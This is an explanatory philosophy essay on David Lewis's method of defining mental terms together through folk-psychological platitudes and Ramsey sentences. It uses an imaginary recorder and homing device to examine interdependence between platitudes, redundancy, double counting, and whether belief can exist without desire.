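# Interdependence, redundancy and double counting among folk-psychological platitudes

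## Folk psychology as a theory that defines its terms together

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of understanding people through what they perceive, believe, want and feel. For example, someone might explain a neighbour's walk to the shop by saying that she wants milk and thinks the shop is open. The American philosopher David Lewis held that this practice rests on commonplaces about the mind, which he called platitudes. He thought they work like the laws of a scientific theory, together giving the mental words in them their meaning. He set out the general method of defining terms this way in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). His account is a form of functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes as the doctrine that a state is a thought, a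 desire or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of.

The account lets us ask how many of the platitudes hold of a being whose mind is in doubt, such as an animal, an infant or a machine. Counting them is difficult for two reasons. First, the platitudes define mental states partly by their relations to one another, so a being without desires may for that reason lack something that the definition of belief requires. Second, platitudes overlap. Two of them may express the same point, or hold of the same beings for the same reason, and a plain count then gives that point or reason too much weight. Both difficulties come from the form of Lewis's definitions, which he chose to avoid a circularity that an earlier theory, behaviourism, had been unable to escape.

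### The circle in behavioural definitions

Logical behaviourists, of whom Gilbert Ryle is the best known, wanted to translate every statement about a mind into a statement about dispositions to behave. On this view, "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that Amelia will tend to drink if someone offers her water. The belief that it will rain can't be translated simply as a tendency to carry an umbrella. As Gilbert Harman pointed out in a passage that Bealer (1978) quotes in *An Inconsistency in Functionalism*, a person who expects rain carries an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Gene, who believes that it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain.

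The behaviourist can add the missing condition and say that people who believe that it will rain carry umbrellas if they want to stay dry. The definition of belief then contains the word "want", so the behaviourist must also define wanting to stay dry. The obvious definition is a tendency to carry an umbrella when one believes that it will rain, but this makes the two definitions circular, because each uses the term that the other defines.

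The causes of beliefs and desires show the same interdependence. Bealer observes that going without food may produce a desire for food in someone who believes that eating relieves hunger, but may not in someone who believes that eating will bring on cramps. Similarly, reading a page of a medical text produces a belief about cramps only if the reader wants to do the reasoning the text requires. A reader who wants only to eat, whatever the risk, may never form the belief. So we cannot pick out either belief or desire by its causes or the behavior it produces without referring to the other.

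Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that treating such cases as exceptions, covered by the phrase "other things being equal", misses the point. The person who does not want to reveal what she believes is a counterexample to a definition of belief in terms of what people would assert, but her case also shows a connection between belief and desire that belongs to the nature of both. A definition that replaces this connection with a general proviso leaves out part of what it set out to define. Experimental psychologists studying animal learning had a similar problem. They kept their rats below normal body weight, and so relied on the rats' wanting food, while their official theory mentioned only stimuli and responses.

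Lewis had identified the problem with behaviourist definitions in an earlier paper, from 1966, which Bealer also quotes. A behaviourist may use one mental term to define another only if the terms form a hierarchy, in which those at the bottom are defined without mental terms and a reader can work upwards to eliminate the rest. Belief and desire do not form such a hierarchy, because any definition of either has to mention the other. The solution is to define all the mental terms together.

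### The detective's story

Lewis introduces his method with a detective who explains a murder to people gathered in a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. In his account, X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda seventeen years ago, and Y and Z conferred last week in a bar in Reading. On Tuesday night at 11:17, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and seventeen minutes later X gave Z the lead pipe in the billiard room. The story goes on with many more such details. The listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" used this way before, so everything they know about what the names mean comes from the story.

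Lewis calls such new names T-terms, for "theoretical", and every word that the listeners already understood an O-term, for "old" or "original". O-terms can include mathematical terms and words like "because", so they need not describe anything observable. T-terms can name ordinary things, such as the people X, Y and Z.

Suppose the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. Then they are its only realization. Anyone who learns this has to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Lewis insists that this is a deduction. The detective laid out three roles and reserved three names for whoever occupied them, so finding the occupants settles whom the names stand for. It makes no difference that X's role involves Y and Z, and theirs involve X, because the listeners could look for three people who fitted the story together without finding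 X first.

If the story fits nobody, the names are like "the moon of Venus", a phrase we understand but which refers to nothing. If it also fits Green, White and Scarlet, then "X" is like "the moon of Mars", which doesn't pick out a single moon because Mars has two. Lewis would say in both cases that the story was false and that the names referred to nothing.

### From the postulate to the definition

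The general method follows the same steps. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, its postulate, and write it so that the new terms show:

T[t]

Here t stands for the whole series of new terms t₁ to tₙ. Lewis assumes that all of them are names, which costs nothing, since one can always replace "is F" by "has F-hood" and so turn a predicate into the name of a property. Next, take out the new terms and put variables in their places, the same variable wherever the same term stood:

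T[x]

Only old terms are left. Any series of n things that makes this formula true, with the old terms keeping their ordinary meanings, is a realization of the theory. Put "there exist" in front and the result is the theory's Ramsey sentence, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey:

∃x T[x]

The Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has at least one realization. It contains none of the new terms and gives no account of what they mean, but it still implies every sentence in the old vocabulary that the postulate implies.

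Rudolf Carnap had proposed to supply that with a conditional: if the theory has a realization, then the new terms name the members of one. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* rejects the proposal because it is too permissive. For a theory like that of phlogiston, which nothing realizes, Carnap's conditional leaves open what "phlogiston" names, when the right answer is that it names nothing. For a theory with several realizations the conditional has the terms name the members of one of them, without settling which. Lewis therefore requires a single realization, ∃!x T[x], and adds that the terms name nothing where there is none or more than one. The two conditions together are equivalent to a definition:

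t = the unique series x such that T[x]

Each term names the thing in its own position in the one series that satisfies the theory, so t₁ names the first member and t₂ the second. The right-hand side of each definition contains only old terms, so the definitions are not circular. The terms get their reference together, and if nothing satisfies the theory, none of them refers. Lewis treats the uniqueness requirement as a testable hypothesis about how people use language. If an audience that discovered two realizations would still call the theory true, then Carnap was right about uniqueness and Lewis was wrong.

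For belief and desire, Bealer writes out the smallest case, in a form that H. P. Grice had used. Let A be a psychological theory with two mental relations, believing and desiring, and two kinds of behaviour, O₁ and O₂. Replace the two mental relations by variables B and D. Then:

x believes y if and only if ∃B ∃D [A(B, D, O₁, O₂) and B(x, y)]

x desires y if and only if ∃B ∃D [A(B, D, O₁, O₂) and D(x, y)]

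(This version requires at least one realization, whereas Lewis requires exactly one.) The two definitions are identical up to the last clause. Each contains the whole theory, so the definition of belief includes everything in the theory about the unnamed D. Belief and desire depend on each other here in the sense that each definition requires something to fill the other role, although neither word occurs in the definition of the other.

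Schlosser maintains that behaviourists can use this device too, if they let the variables range over the causal bases of dispositions. These are the inner properties that ground a tendency to behave, as a molecular structure grounds the fragility of a glass. If he is right, the circle is broken by referring to inner states that can act on one another, which behaviourists can do as well as functionalists.

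Bealer uses the pair of definitions to argue that, once the distinction is precise, functional definitions of mental terms exist if and only if ordinary explicit definitions do, so nobody can both reject the ordinary kind and defend the functional kind. But his ordinary definitions include a hierarchy of second-order formulas, far richer than "tends to carry an umbrella". The umbrella case counts against simple behavioural translations, but it is much less clear whether it counts against everything in that hierarchy. Lewis's way of avoiding the circle does not depend on the answer.

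### Platitudes, and how many of them must hold

To apply the method to the mind, Lewis asks the reader to collect all the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and responses cause one another. Most would have the same form: someone in a given combination of mental states who receives a given stimulus tends, with some probability, to go into further mental states and behave in certain ways. Others classify one mental state as a kind of another, as in "toothache is a kind of pain". Lewis includes only platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. He does so because the meanings of words are common knowledge, so whatever fixes those meanings must be too.

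Lewis treats belief as one state that relates a person to a proposition, much as temperature relates an object to a number, rather than treating each belief as a separate kind of state. A platitude about belief therefore covers all propositions, so the list of platitudes can stay short.

Lewis tells a story in which someone introduced mental words such as "belief" by proposing a theory. He calls the story a myth, but a good one, because he thinks our mental words mean what they would mean if it were true. He admits that he has not tested this. His only evidence, which is thin, is that many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible, as they would if the platitudes linking mind and behaviour were close to true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) objects that Lewis assumes that common sense characterises mental states by their causes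 and effects, and that a functionalist's intuitions are a poor guide to what most people think. It also raises the possibility that people acquire their everyday psychology through culture, in which case the platitudes may vary between societies. Any serious list of platitudes therefore needs evidence about what people take for granted.

Defining mental terms together may also be too strict. If pain is defined partly in terms of elaborate beliefs and desires, then animals that lack them cannot share our pains. And if the platitudes form one long conjunction, a single false platitude makes the whole theory false, so one popular error about the mind would show that nobody has ever believed anything. Lewis offers two ways to loosen the requirement.

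One of them is near-realization. Suppose the detective got a time wrong, and Y went up to the attic at 11:37. Strictly, the story is then true of nobody, but a slightly corrected story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and it would be perverse to deny that Plum is X. So the terms name the members of the nearest realization, as long as there is only one nearest and it is near enough. Lewis grants that this notion is hard to analyse but thinks it is easy to understand. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* suggests avoiding it by treating a slightly weaker theory, whose realizations are exactly the near-realizations of the original, as the one that introduced the terms.

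Lewis's other device, the cluster clause, builds the tolerance into the postulate itself. It joins with "or" every conjunction that contains most of the platitudes. The resulting sentence is true if any one of these conjunctions is true, so it can be true even if a few platitudes are false. Near-realization allows small corrections within a platitude, as with the time on the attic clock, and depends on how close the result is, whereas the cluster clause drops whole platitudes and counts the rest equally. Lewis also considers, without endorsing it, a version in which every realization must satisfy certain platitudes outside the cluster, such as the platitude that nobody believes himself to be in pain without being in pain.

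The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not easy to specify what counts as an approximate realization. Some functionalists prefer to require that a defining subset of the theory be realized. But choosing the subset means drawing a line between what belongs to the concept of belief and what people merely happen to know about beliefs, and many philosophers doubt that this line exists.

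### Six platitudes and two systems

A small theory with six platitudes and three mental roles (perception, belief and desire) shows what the cluster clause does. A role here is the pattern of causes and effects that the platitudes assign to one kind of mental state, and the role's occupant is whichever state of a system fits that pattern.

| Platitude | Perception | Belief | Desire | Links to the world outside the mind |
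|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1. Things in view cause perceptions of them. | yes | | | things in view |
| P2. Perceiving that p tends to cause believing that p. | yes | yes | | |
| P3. Believing p and "if p then q" tends to cause believing q. | | yes | | |
| P4. Desiring q and believing that doing a brings q about tends to cause doing a. | | yes | yes | doing a |
| P5. Unmet needs tend to cause desires for what would meet them. | | | yes | unmet needs |
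| P6. Desiring q tends to cause looking out for q. | | | yes | looking out for q |

"Looking out for q" stands for behaviour such as turning one's eyes towards the place where q may appear. P4 is a shortened version of what people take for granted. A fuller version would add that the agent has no stronger conflicting desire, thinks the action is within her power, and sees no better way to get q. These additions introduce no new roles.

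Put variables x, y and z for perceiving, believing and desiring, and the Ramsey sentence reads as follows. There exist x, y and z such that things in view cause one to bear x to them; bearing x to p tends to cause bearing y to p; bearing y to p and to "if p then q" tends to cause bearing y to q; bearing z to q and y to "doing a brings q about" tends to cause doing a; unmet needs tend to cause one to bear z to what would meet them; and bearing z to q tends to cause looking out for q. Belief is then the second member of the triple that makes all this true. (In a real human being so short a theory would probably fit more than one triple. It is for working through examples, and nobody would propose it as an analysis of belief.)

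P2 and P4 are the linking platitudes, those that mention two or more roles. They make perception and desire the partner roles of belief, meaning that the definition of belief mentions both. Perception and desire each have belief as their only partner. Without P2 and P4, the theory would split into three separate pieces, one for each role. The piece for belief would be P3 alone, which doesn't link belief to the senses or to action. Belief is connected to the outside world only through its partners, as in the umbrella case.

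Two imaginary systems, a recorder and a homing device, satisfy different sets of platitudes. The recorder takes in its surroundings through a camera, stores what the camera registers, and draws conclusions from it. It has no desires and does not act on what it knows. It satisfies P1, P2 and P3. The homing device also has working sensors. An operator sets its goals, and it acts on them using a built-in map of which movements lead where, turning its sensors towards whatever it is seeking. It satisfies P1, P4 and P6. It fails P2 because its sensor readings never change the map, P3 because it draws no inferences, and P5 because its goals come from the operator and not from its own needs.

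For this purpose, a system satisfies a platitude only if it has states that do what the platitude describes. The recorder has no desires, so it does not satisfy P4, even though it never has a desire that fails to produce action.

Each system satisfies three of the six platitudes. Lewis put no number on "most", but the natural reading is more than half, so at least four. There are 15 ways of choosing four platitudes out of six, so a system meets the cluster clause if it satisfies at least one of 15 conjunctions, such as P1, P2, P3 and P4. Conjunctions of five or six platitudes need not be listed separately, since any system that satisfies one of them also satisfies a conjunction of four. Neither the recorder nor the homing device satisfies any of the 15, and each is one platitude short of satisfying three of them. They get the same score on a plain count, although the recorder has no occupant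 at all for one of the three roles and the homing device has at least a candidate for each. The count also depends on how one divides the platitudes.

### Four relations among platitudes

Someone who says that two of these platitudes are "connected", or "not independent", could mean any of four things.

The definition of one role may mention another role, as the definition of belief mentions desire because of P4. This dependence comes from what the words mean, and it holds whether or not any system satisfies the platitudes. It does not make any platitude superfluous or imply that a system which satisfies one platitude about belief will satisfy the others. The recorder satisfies P2 but not P4, and the homing device satisfies P4 but not P2.

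One platitude may entail another. Suppose somebody adds a seventh item to the list: perceiving that it is raining tends to cause believing that it is raining. P2 covers every proposition, so it entails the new item, which adds nothing. This redundancy is a logical relation, and one can detect it by reading the list, without examining any system. In a count of platitudes, though, the new item would have the same weight as P4.

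A single mechanism may make a system satisfy several platitudes. In the homing device, the register that holds the current goal both drives the motors and points the sensors, so the device satisfies both P4 and P6. Neither platitude entails the other. If an engineer bolted the sensors in place, the device would still satisfy P4 but not P6. But if most devices of this type have such a register, the two platitudes will usually hold or fail together. One learns about this correlation by studying how systems work.

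Finally, an examiner may use one test to score several items. She stores in the recorder the rule that if the street is wet then it has rained, later shows it a wet street, and asks whether it has rained. The recorder answers yes, and she ticks P1 because it registered the street, P2 because it stored what it registered, and P3 because it drew the conclusion. All three ticks may be correct, and each may reflect a separate mechanism, but she has made only one observation. If she treats the ticks as three independent pieces of evidence, she is double counting. If the recorder turns out to answer yes to every question, she has to withdraw all three ticks.

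## What the definition says when one role is unfilled

The recorder has states that fill the roles of perception and belief, but nothing that fills the role of desire. Taken strictly, Lewis's definitions imply that it has no perceptions or beliefs either. Lewis explains why on the last page of his 1972 paper, while answering an objection about introspection.

### "Stand or fall together"

Some philosophers hold that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain. A causal definition of pain seems to rule this out. Pain and the belief that one is in pain are different states, and if each is whatever occupies a certain causal role, it is hard to see why the belief could never occur without the pain. Lewis answers that he does not know whether introspection is infallible, but that his definitions allow for this because on his account the mental terms "stand or fall together", meaning that if common-sense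 psychology fails, none of them names anything.

In his example, Lewis supposes that the platitude ruling out false beliefs about being in pain stands outside the cluster, so that every realization must satisfy it. He also supposes that this platitude is so important that states which violate it do not even nearly realize the theory. If the state that usually occupies the role of believing oneself to be in pain then occurs in someone without the state that usually occupies the pain role, his states do not realize the theory, even nearly. The first state is therefore no longer the belief that he is in pain, and the second is no longer pain. Lewis concludes that this person is in no mental state whatever. False beliefs about being in pain are then impossible, but only because anyone who seemed to have one would have no beliefs at all.

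Lewis adds in a parenthesis that he neither endorses nor repudiates the two suppositions, so the passage is poor evidence that he thought one unfilled role could leave a person with no mental states. But the claim that either all the terms refer or none do follows from how he sets up the definitions, even without the suppositions.

In his eighth footnote, Lewis assumes that the postulate is false if any of the new terms names nothing. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* concedes that this would be a bad assumption about sentences in general, since "There is no such substance as phlogiston" is true precisely because "phlogiston" names nothing. But the assumption is reasonable for a sentence that introduces new terms. The postulate then implies that each new term names something. The definitions imply the converse, that if any one of the terms names something, the postulate is true. Belief is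 defined as the second member of the only triple that realizes the theory, so if there is such a thing as belief, there is such a triple, and its third member is desire. Given the definitions, "there is such a thing as belief", "there is such a thing as desire" and the theory as a whole are all equivalent, so even "Anna believes that it is raining" implies the whole theory.

In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis puts the same idea in terms of three mental names, L, M and N. The role of M is to come second in a triplet of states that jointly occupy the LMN-role, and defining the three names is a "package deal". He also allows different states to occupy a role in different kinds of creature, so that human pain might be one state and Martian pain another. The question is therefore whether recorders, as a kind, have three states that jointly play the roles of perception, belief and desire, and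 they have only two. A woman who wants nothing at the moment differs from a recorder because human beings have a state that plays the role of desire, whether or not she is in it now.

### Scoring platitudes about a missing state

Scoring the recorder on the six platitudes requires a rule for P4, P5 and P6, which all mention desire. Counting them as false, as in the first section, gives the recorder 3 of 6.

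Under another rule, the platitudes are conditionals, and each counts as true when its "if" part never applies. P4 becomes "If the system desires q and believes that doing a brings q about, it tends to do a." The recorder never desires anything, so P4 and P6 are vacuously true. P5 is different because desire comes in its "then" part. If the recorder has an unmet need, perhaps for power, and forms no desire for what would meet it, P5 is false. The recorder therefore scores 5 of 6, or 6 of 6 if it has no needs.

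A scorer could also drop the platitudes about desire as inapplicable. The recorder then scores 3 of 3.

The table applies the three rules to some other systems as well. It assumes that the homing device needs power.

| System | Count as false | Count as vacuously true | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder that needs power | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Recorder with no needs | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
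| Homing device | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Homing device with its map erased | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Stone | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 0 |

If vacuous truth counts, a stone gets a perfect score, because it has nothing in view and no beliefs, needs or desires that could conflict with a platitude. Erasing the homing device's map, its only candidate for belief, raises the device's score from three to four and gives it a majority. Dropping the platitudes about an unfilled role has a similar effect, since erasing the map then raises the device's proportion from a half to two thirds. Only the first rule lowers the score of a system that loses a role.

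Vacuous truth is sometimes acceptable. The woman who wants nothing at the moment satisfies P4, because she would tend to fill the kettle if she wanted coffee and thought that filling it would help. The conditional describes a state that she could be in, but the recorder has no such state.

Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* uses the logician Dana Scott's logic, in which an empty name really names nothing and a simple sentence containing one is still either true or false, depending on the rest of the sentence. Lewis rejects the view of Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson that such a sentence has no truth value, because he wants the definitions to be true whether or not anything realizes the theory. On the Frege–Strawson view, they would have no truth value if nothing did. Leaving the platitudes about desire out of a score amounts to applying that view to the score. Scott's logic leaves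 open whether simple sentences with empty names are false, but the assumption in the footnote makes the postulate false if any of its terms is empty.

The formalism therefore supports the first rule but not the score of 3 of 6. If "desire" names nothing in the recorder, then "perception" and "belief" name nothing either, so P1, P2 and P3 also contain empty terms. By the same rule they are false, and the recorder scores 0 of 6. To get 3, the scorer has to put the recorder's sensor state in the place of perception and its store in the place of belief, leave the third place blank, and see which platitudes hold. That is a reasonable way to describe the recorder, but Lewis does not define belief for a triple with a blank in it.

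### When any state can stand in for desire

The cluster clause creates a new problem, although it might seem to help because a majority of the platitudes need not mention every role. Lewis does not make the argument below, but it uses only his definitions.

Suppose that platitudes about perception and belief alone make up a majority of a longer list, and that the recorder's sensor state s and store m satisfy them. None of these platitudes is about desire, so the triple (s, m, z) satisfies the postulate whatever z is. It could be the recorder's temperature, weight or age. The Ramsey sentence is true, but there are as many realizations as there are candidates for z, and Lewis requires exactly one. So none of the three terms names anything, not even "perception" and "belief", although every realization has s in the first place and m in the second.

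We can work out when a list allows this. Let n be the number of platitudes, k the number that mention a given role, and r the number needed for a majority. A majority can leave the role out altogether if

n − k ≥ r

In the six-platitude theory, n is 6 and r is 4. Desire and belief each appear in three platitudes, so only three platitudes omit desire and only three omit belief, one fewer than required. Perception appears only in P1 and P2, so the other four platitudes make a majority without it. Even this small theory therefore has the problem with perception.

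The definition has this problem even for an ordinary human being who satisfies all six platitudes. Her perceiving, believing and desiring realize the theory. But if we replace perceiving with an irrelevant relation, such as being older than something, the new triple still satisfies P3 to P6. There are then at least two realizations, so on a strict reading she has no beliefs either.

We could handle her case by extending Lewis's provision for near-realization. We would rank triples by how many platitudes they satisfy and let the terms name the members of the highest-ranked triple. Her perceiving, believing and desiring satisfy six, while the triple with "being older than" satisfies only four. The ranking does not help with the recorder. None of its states satisfies any platitude about desire, so the triples that fill that role with its temperature, weight or age tie.

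### Ways to keep belief without desire

The simplest repair is to let a term refer if it has the same occupant in every realization. In the recorder, "perception" then names s and "belief" names m, while "desire" names nothing. *Radical Interpretation PS* proposes something similar for a person, Karl, to whom several eligible schemes of interpretation assign conflicting attitudes and meanings. We may credit Karl only with what all the schemes assign or, "more daringly", with everything that any of them assigns. The second option would fail for the recorder, since its temperature and its weight would both be desire. The first option gives the recorder beliefs and no desires, which is probably what most people would say about it.

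This repair gives up the claim that either all the terms refer or none do. It also works only if the list has enough platitudes about the roles that are filled. The recorder does not satisfy a majority of the platitudes on the six-platitude list, so it has no realizations that could agree. Whether it has beliefs would then depend on how many platitudes about perception and belief someone had written down.

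We could instead restrict what may occupy a role, for example by admitting only fairly natural properties. These reflect real similarities between things, unlike gerrymandered properties such as being a club or a tub or a pub. Lewis used this restriction in the 1980s to answer arguments by Hilary Putnam that seemed to make every consistent theory true. Leuenberger (2010) explains in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language* that the restriction answers those arguments. But Lewis later in effect conceded that it does not guarantee each term a unique referent, and said this did not worry him. The recorder's temperature and weight are fairly natural properties, so the restriction shortens the list of candidates for desire but leaves more than one.

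A stricter rule would require the occupant of each role to satisfy at least one platitude that mentions the role. "Being older than" could then no longer count as perception. The recorder would have no realization, so it would have neither beliefs nor desires. This rule needs a defence, because it makes part of what people take for granted about desire essential to the meaning of "belief". What most puzzles Papineau (1996) about definitions of this kind, in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, is that there seems to be no fact about which of our assumptions belong in them. He argues that this imprecision does not normally make a term's reference indeterminate. The recorder seems to be an exception. If the list of platitudes is long enough, whether "belief" refers to the recorder's store or to nothing depends on whether the theory requires at least one platitude about desire.

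Lewis later relaxed the uniqueness requirement. In 1994 he suggested that when two sets of states fill the roles, it might be better, "sometimes or always", to say that the names are ambiguous than that they refer to nothing. He now leaned the same way about "the moon of Mars". An ambiguity between two moons is tolerable. In the recorder's case, "desire" would be ambiguous between all of the recorder's states, which is hardly better than naming nothing. But "belief" would name m however the ambiguity was resolved.

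The same paper allows a name to refer to a state that occupies its role imperfectly. A name lacks a referent only if nothing comes close to occupying its role. If we applied this to one name at a time, the recorder's store could count as an imperfect case of belief. But under the package deal, a state occupies the belief role by being second in a triplet that jointly fills the LMN-role, so we would have to decide whether a triplet with a useless third member fills that role well enough. Lewis did not expect such questions always to have answers. He supposed it indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", a term from phlogiston theory, refers to oxygen or to nothing.

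I find the agreement rule the most attractive of these for a system like the recorder, but it is a change to Lewis's theory, not an interpretation of it.

### Newman's objection

All these repairs assume that the platitudes about perception and belief pick out s and m. The platitudes can do this only if they connect the roles to things we can already describe. If they related mental states only to one another, the Ramsey sentence would describe only a pattern of relations, and almost any collection of things fits such a pattern if we can choose the relations freely.

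The mathematician M. H. A. Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's account of our knowledge of the physical world. Set theory treats any set of pairs as a relation, so if we know only that some relations give a collection a certain structure, we know nothing about the collection except how many members it has. The objection to functionalism is that a Ramsey sentence about the mind adds only how many states there are to the facts about stimuli and behaviour, which would make functionalism little more than behaviourism.

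A theory of pain might consist of two platitudes, that pinpricks cause pain and that pain causes crying out. Its Ramsey sentence is that there is some x such that pinpricks cause x and x causes crying out. If we also replace "causes" with a variable, the sentence requires only that some relation R links pinpricks to some x and that x to crying out. Then x could be the roundness of the Moon, and R could be the relation that holds only between pinpricks and the Moon's roundness and between the Moon's roundness and crying out. The sentence would be true even if there were no pain.

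Lewis can reply that "causes" is an O-term, and so not a term to replace. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he gives the same reply to John Winnie's proof that scientific theories always have more than one realization. Winnie let the meaning of an old term like "bigger than" vary when it applied to theoretical entities. Lewis accepts the proof but denies that most of Winnie's alternatives are realizations in his sense, because he holds the meanings of such terms fixed for everything they apply to. If the meaning of "causes" is fixed, the roundness of the Moon is not a candidate for pain, because pinpricks do not cause it.

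An example in McCullagh's *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness* (2000) shows how much difference this word makes. Suppose the only platitude about sight is that if something is near George, he sees it. The Ramsey sentence requires some relation that George bears to everything near him, and nearness itself is such a relation. The platitude therefore does not rule out that seeing something is being near it. (McCullagh uses the example only to illustrate the procedure.) P1 is harder to satisfy because it is a causal claim. A cup's being in view does not cause George to be near it, so nearness fails P1.

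Someone could still propose an artificial property that joins many unrelated conditions with "or". Lewis denies that such properties cause anything. It would be absurd to say that meat fried in Footscray cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora. This seems to me a good answer to Newman's objection for anyone who accepts that we understand causation independently of the theory of mind. A functionalist who wanted to define causation by the same method could not use this answer.

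### The permutation problem

Keeping the old terms fixed does not distinguish two roles that are connected to those terms in exactly the same way. Michael Smith raised this difficulty, the permutation problem, in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He illustrated it with colours, but his main concern was moral terms. Jackson and Pettit, in *Moral Functionalism*, define moral terms the way Lewis defines mental ones, so that an act is right if it has the property that plays the role of rightness in folk morality.

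Lewis's *Naming the Colours* gives the platitude that a red thing before someone's eyes typically causes an experience of redness. The problem arises when we add the corresponding platitude about green and replace the four terms with variables. The result is that things with property r typically cause experience s, and things with property g typically cause experience h. Red and the experience of redness can fill r and s while green and its experience fill g and h, or the two pairs can be swapped, so the theory has two realizations. On Lewis's original rule "red" names nothing, and on his later one it is ambiguous between red and green. The agreement rule does not help, because the two realizations differ in every place.

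Restricting the candidates to natural properties does not help either, since red is no more natural than green. Platitudes about similarity may not be enough, because if all we know is which hues lie next to each other on a circle, we can rotate the circle and every statement stays true.

The obvious reply is to add platitudes about particular things, such as that ripe tomatoes are red and grass is green. This removes the symmetry, but someone who has never heard of tomatoes can know what "red" means, and people in different places may share different examples. Another reply is to point to differences in the structure of the colours themselves. For example, the most vivid yellow is lighter than the most vivid blue, so the two are not interchangeable. For Lewis, such a difference could help define the words only if it were common knowledge.

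In a 1972 footnote, Lewis allows that we might correctly define colours by the sensations they cause and sensations by the colours that cause them. Nobody could learn both sets of words from these definitions alone, "but so what?" This defends the definitions against a charge of circularity, but it does not determine which colour is red. By 1994 he treats a colour and its sensation as jointly filling a complex role, of which the colour's tendency to cause the sensation is only a part. The rest of the role would have to distinguish red and its sensation from the other pairs of colours and sensations.

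In the six-platitude theory, perception and desire cannot change places in this way, because P1 ties perception to things in view and P5 ties desire to unmet needs. These links distinguish the two roles and connect them to the world.

A system without desires has fewer links of this kind, which can make it harder to say which of its states is belief. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations and more likely to have none. Leaving out the platitudes about desire has the opposite effect. Suppose the recorder has two stores that both take in what the camera registers but draw conclusions from it by different rules, so that they sometimes disagree. Both satisfy P2 and P3, and the realizations no longer agree on the second place. Lewis might suggest treating the two stores as one larger state, as he does with a pair of calculator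 registers and the switch that selects between them. But the recorder has no switch, and the stores contradict each other. In a system with desires, P4 could settle which store is belief, because belief would be the one that guided what the system did to get what it wanted.

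## Whether belief without desire is incoherent or partial

On Lewis's strict definitions, the recorder has no beliefs, while on a plain count it satisfies three of the six platitudes. To choose between these verdicts, we need to know how the absence of desire affects belief. It might leave belief incomplete, as a duet is incomplete with only one singer. Or it might leave nothing that we could sensibly call belief, just as a man without a spouse isn't partly married even if he does some of the things married people do.

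An argument for the second answer has four steps:

1. The definition of belief includes what belief does together with desire.
2. A state plays the role of belief only if some other state plays the role of desire.
3. So in a being without desires nothing plays the role of belief, even in part.
4. So a partial score for belief in such a being measures nothing.

The words "even in part" in step 3 do not follow from the first two steps, since a state that fails to play the whole of a role may still play some of it. Step 4 follows from step 3 only if the score is read constitutively, as the degree to which a system realizes the roles. On an evidential reading, a low score might instead indicate, for example, that the examiner has overlooked a desire.

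### Holism about attitudes

Much of the argument's appeal comes from holism, the view that what makes a mental state the state it is depends on its relations to many others. Donald Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970) defends this view. It argues that we cannot assign beliefs to a person one at a time, because each belief makes sense to us only as it fits with the person's other beliefs and with her preferences, intentions, hopes and fears.

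When Gene leaves his umbrella at home, we could say that he expects rain and likes getting wet, or that he expects sunshine and hates getting wet. Both accounts fit his behaviour, and we can decide between them only by considering many of his actions and assigning beliefs and desires together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson took attitudes to be defined by how they make sense of behaviour, judged against norms for what a person ought to believe, want and do, so for him the problem is more than a difficulty in finding out what Gene thinks. None of the recorder's behaviour makes sense as a way of getting something it wants, so a Davidsonian interpreter has only the recorder's inferences to go on.

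Functionalists can reply that these norms are idealized descriptions, like Boyle's law, from which real gases depart to varying degrees. If so, a system can conform to some of the principles connecting belief, desire and action better than to others, and Davidson's picture no longer gives a reason to treat belief as all or nothing.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore, in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), separate two claims that are easy to run together:

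- Weak: necessarily, anyone who believes p also believes something else.
- Strong: there is something else that, necessarily, anyone who believes p also believes.

The difference is in the order of "necessarily" and "there is". Every conversation needs a second person, but no particular person is needed for every conversation. Davidson's examples often support only the weak claim. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that a dog could not believe that something is a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and burn. He added that there is no fixed list of beliefs the dog would need.

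The same distinction applies to kinds of mental state. Perhaps anything with beliefs must also have mental states of some other kind. The recorder meets this requirement, because it has a state that plays much of the role of perception. But the four-step argument needs the stronger claim that anything with beliefs must have desires.

The usual motives for holism do not establish that belief without desire is incoherent. In *Holism*, Block (1998) traces the view mainly to W. V. Quine's doctrine that experience tests our statements about the world together, not one by one. That is a reason to think that a belief depends on other beliefs, but a recorder with no desires can store as many sentences as we like. Block's other motive is that students learn scientific terms like "force" and "mass" together, because nobody can define them in terms the students already know. This gives Lewis a reason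 to define "belief" and "desire" together. But we can learn two words together even if one of the things they name can exist without the other, as a lock can exist without a key.

Anyone who makes the strong claim has to say which links are part of the definition. Fodor and LePore doubt that there is a principled way to do this. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" seems to belong to the meaning of the word, unlike the inference to "dislikes commitment". But if Quine was right that no sharp line separates truths of meaning from other truths, it seems that either every link helps to define a state or none does. Fodor chose the second option and allowed that there could be punctate minds, which have only one belief. On his view, the recorder could have beliefs.

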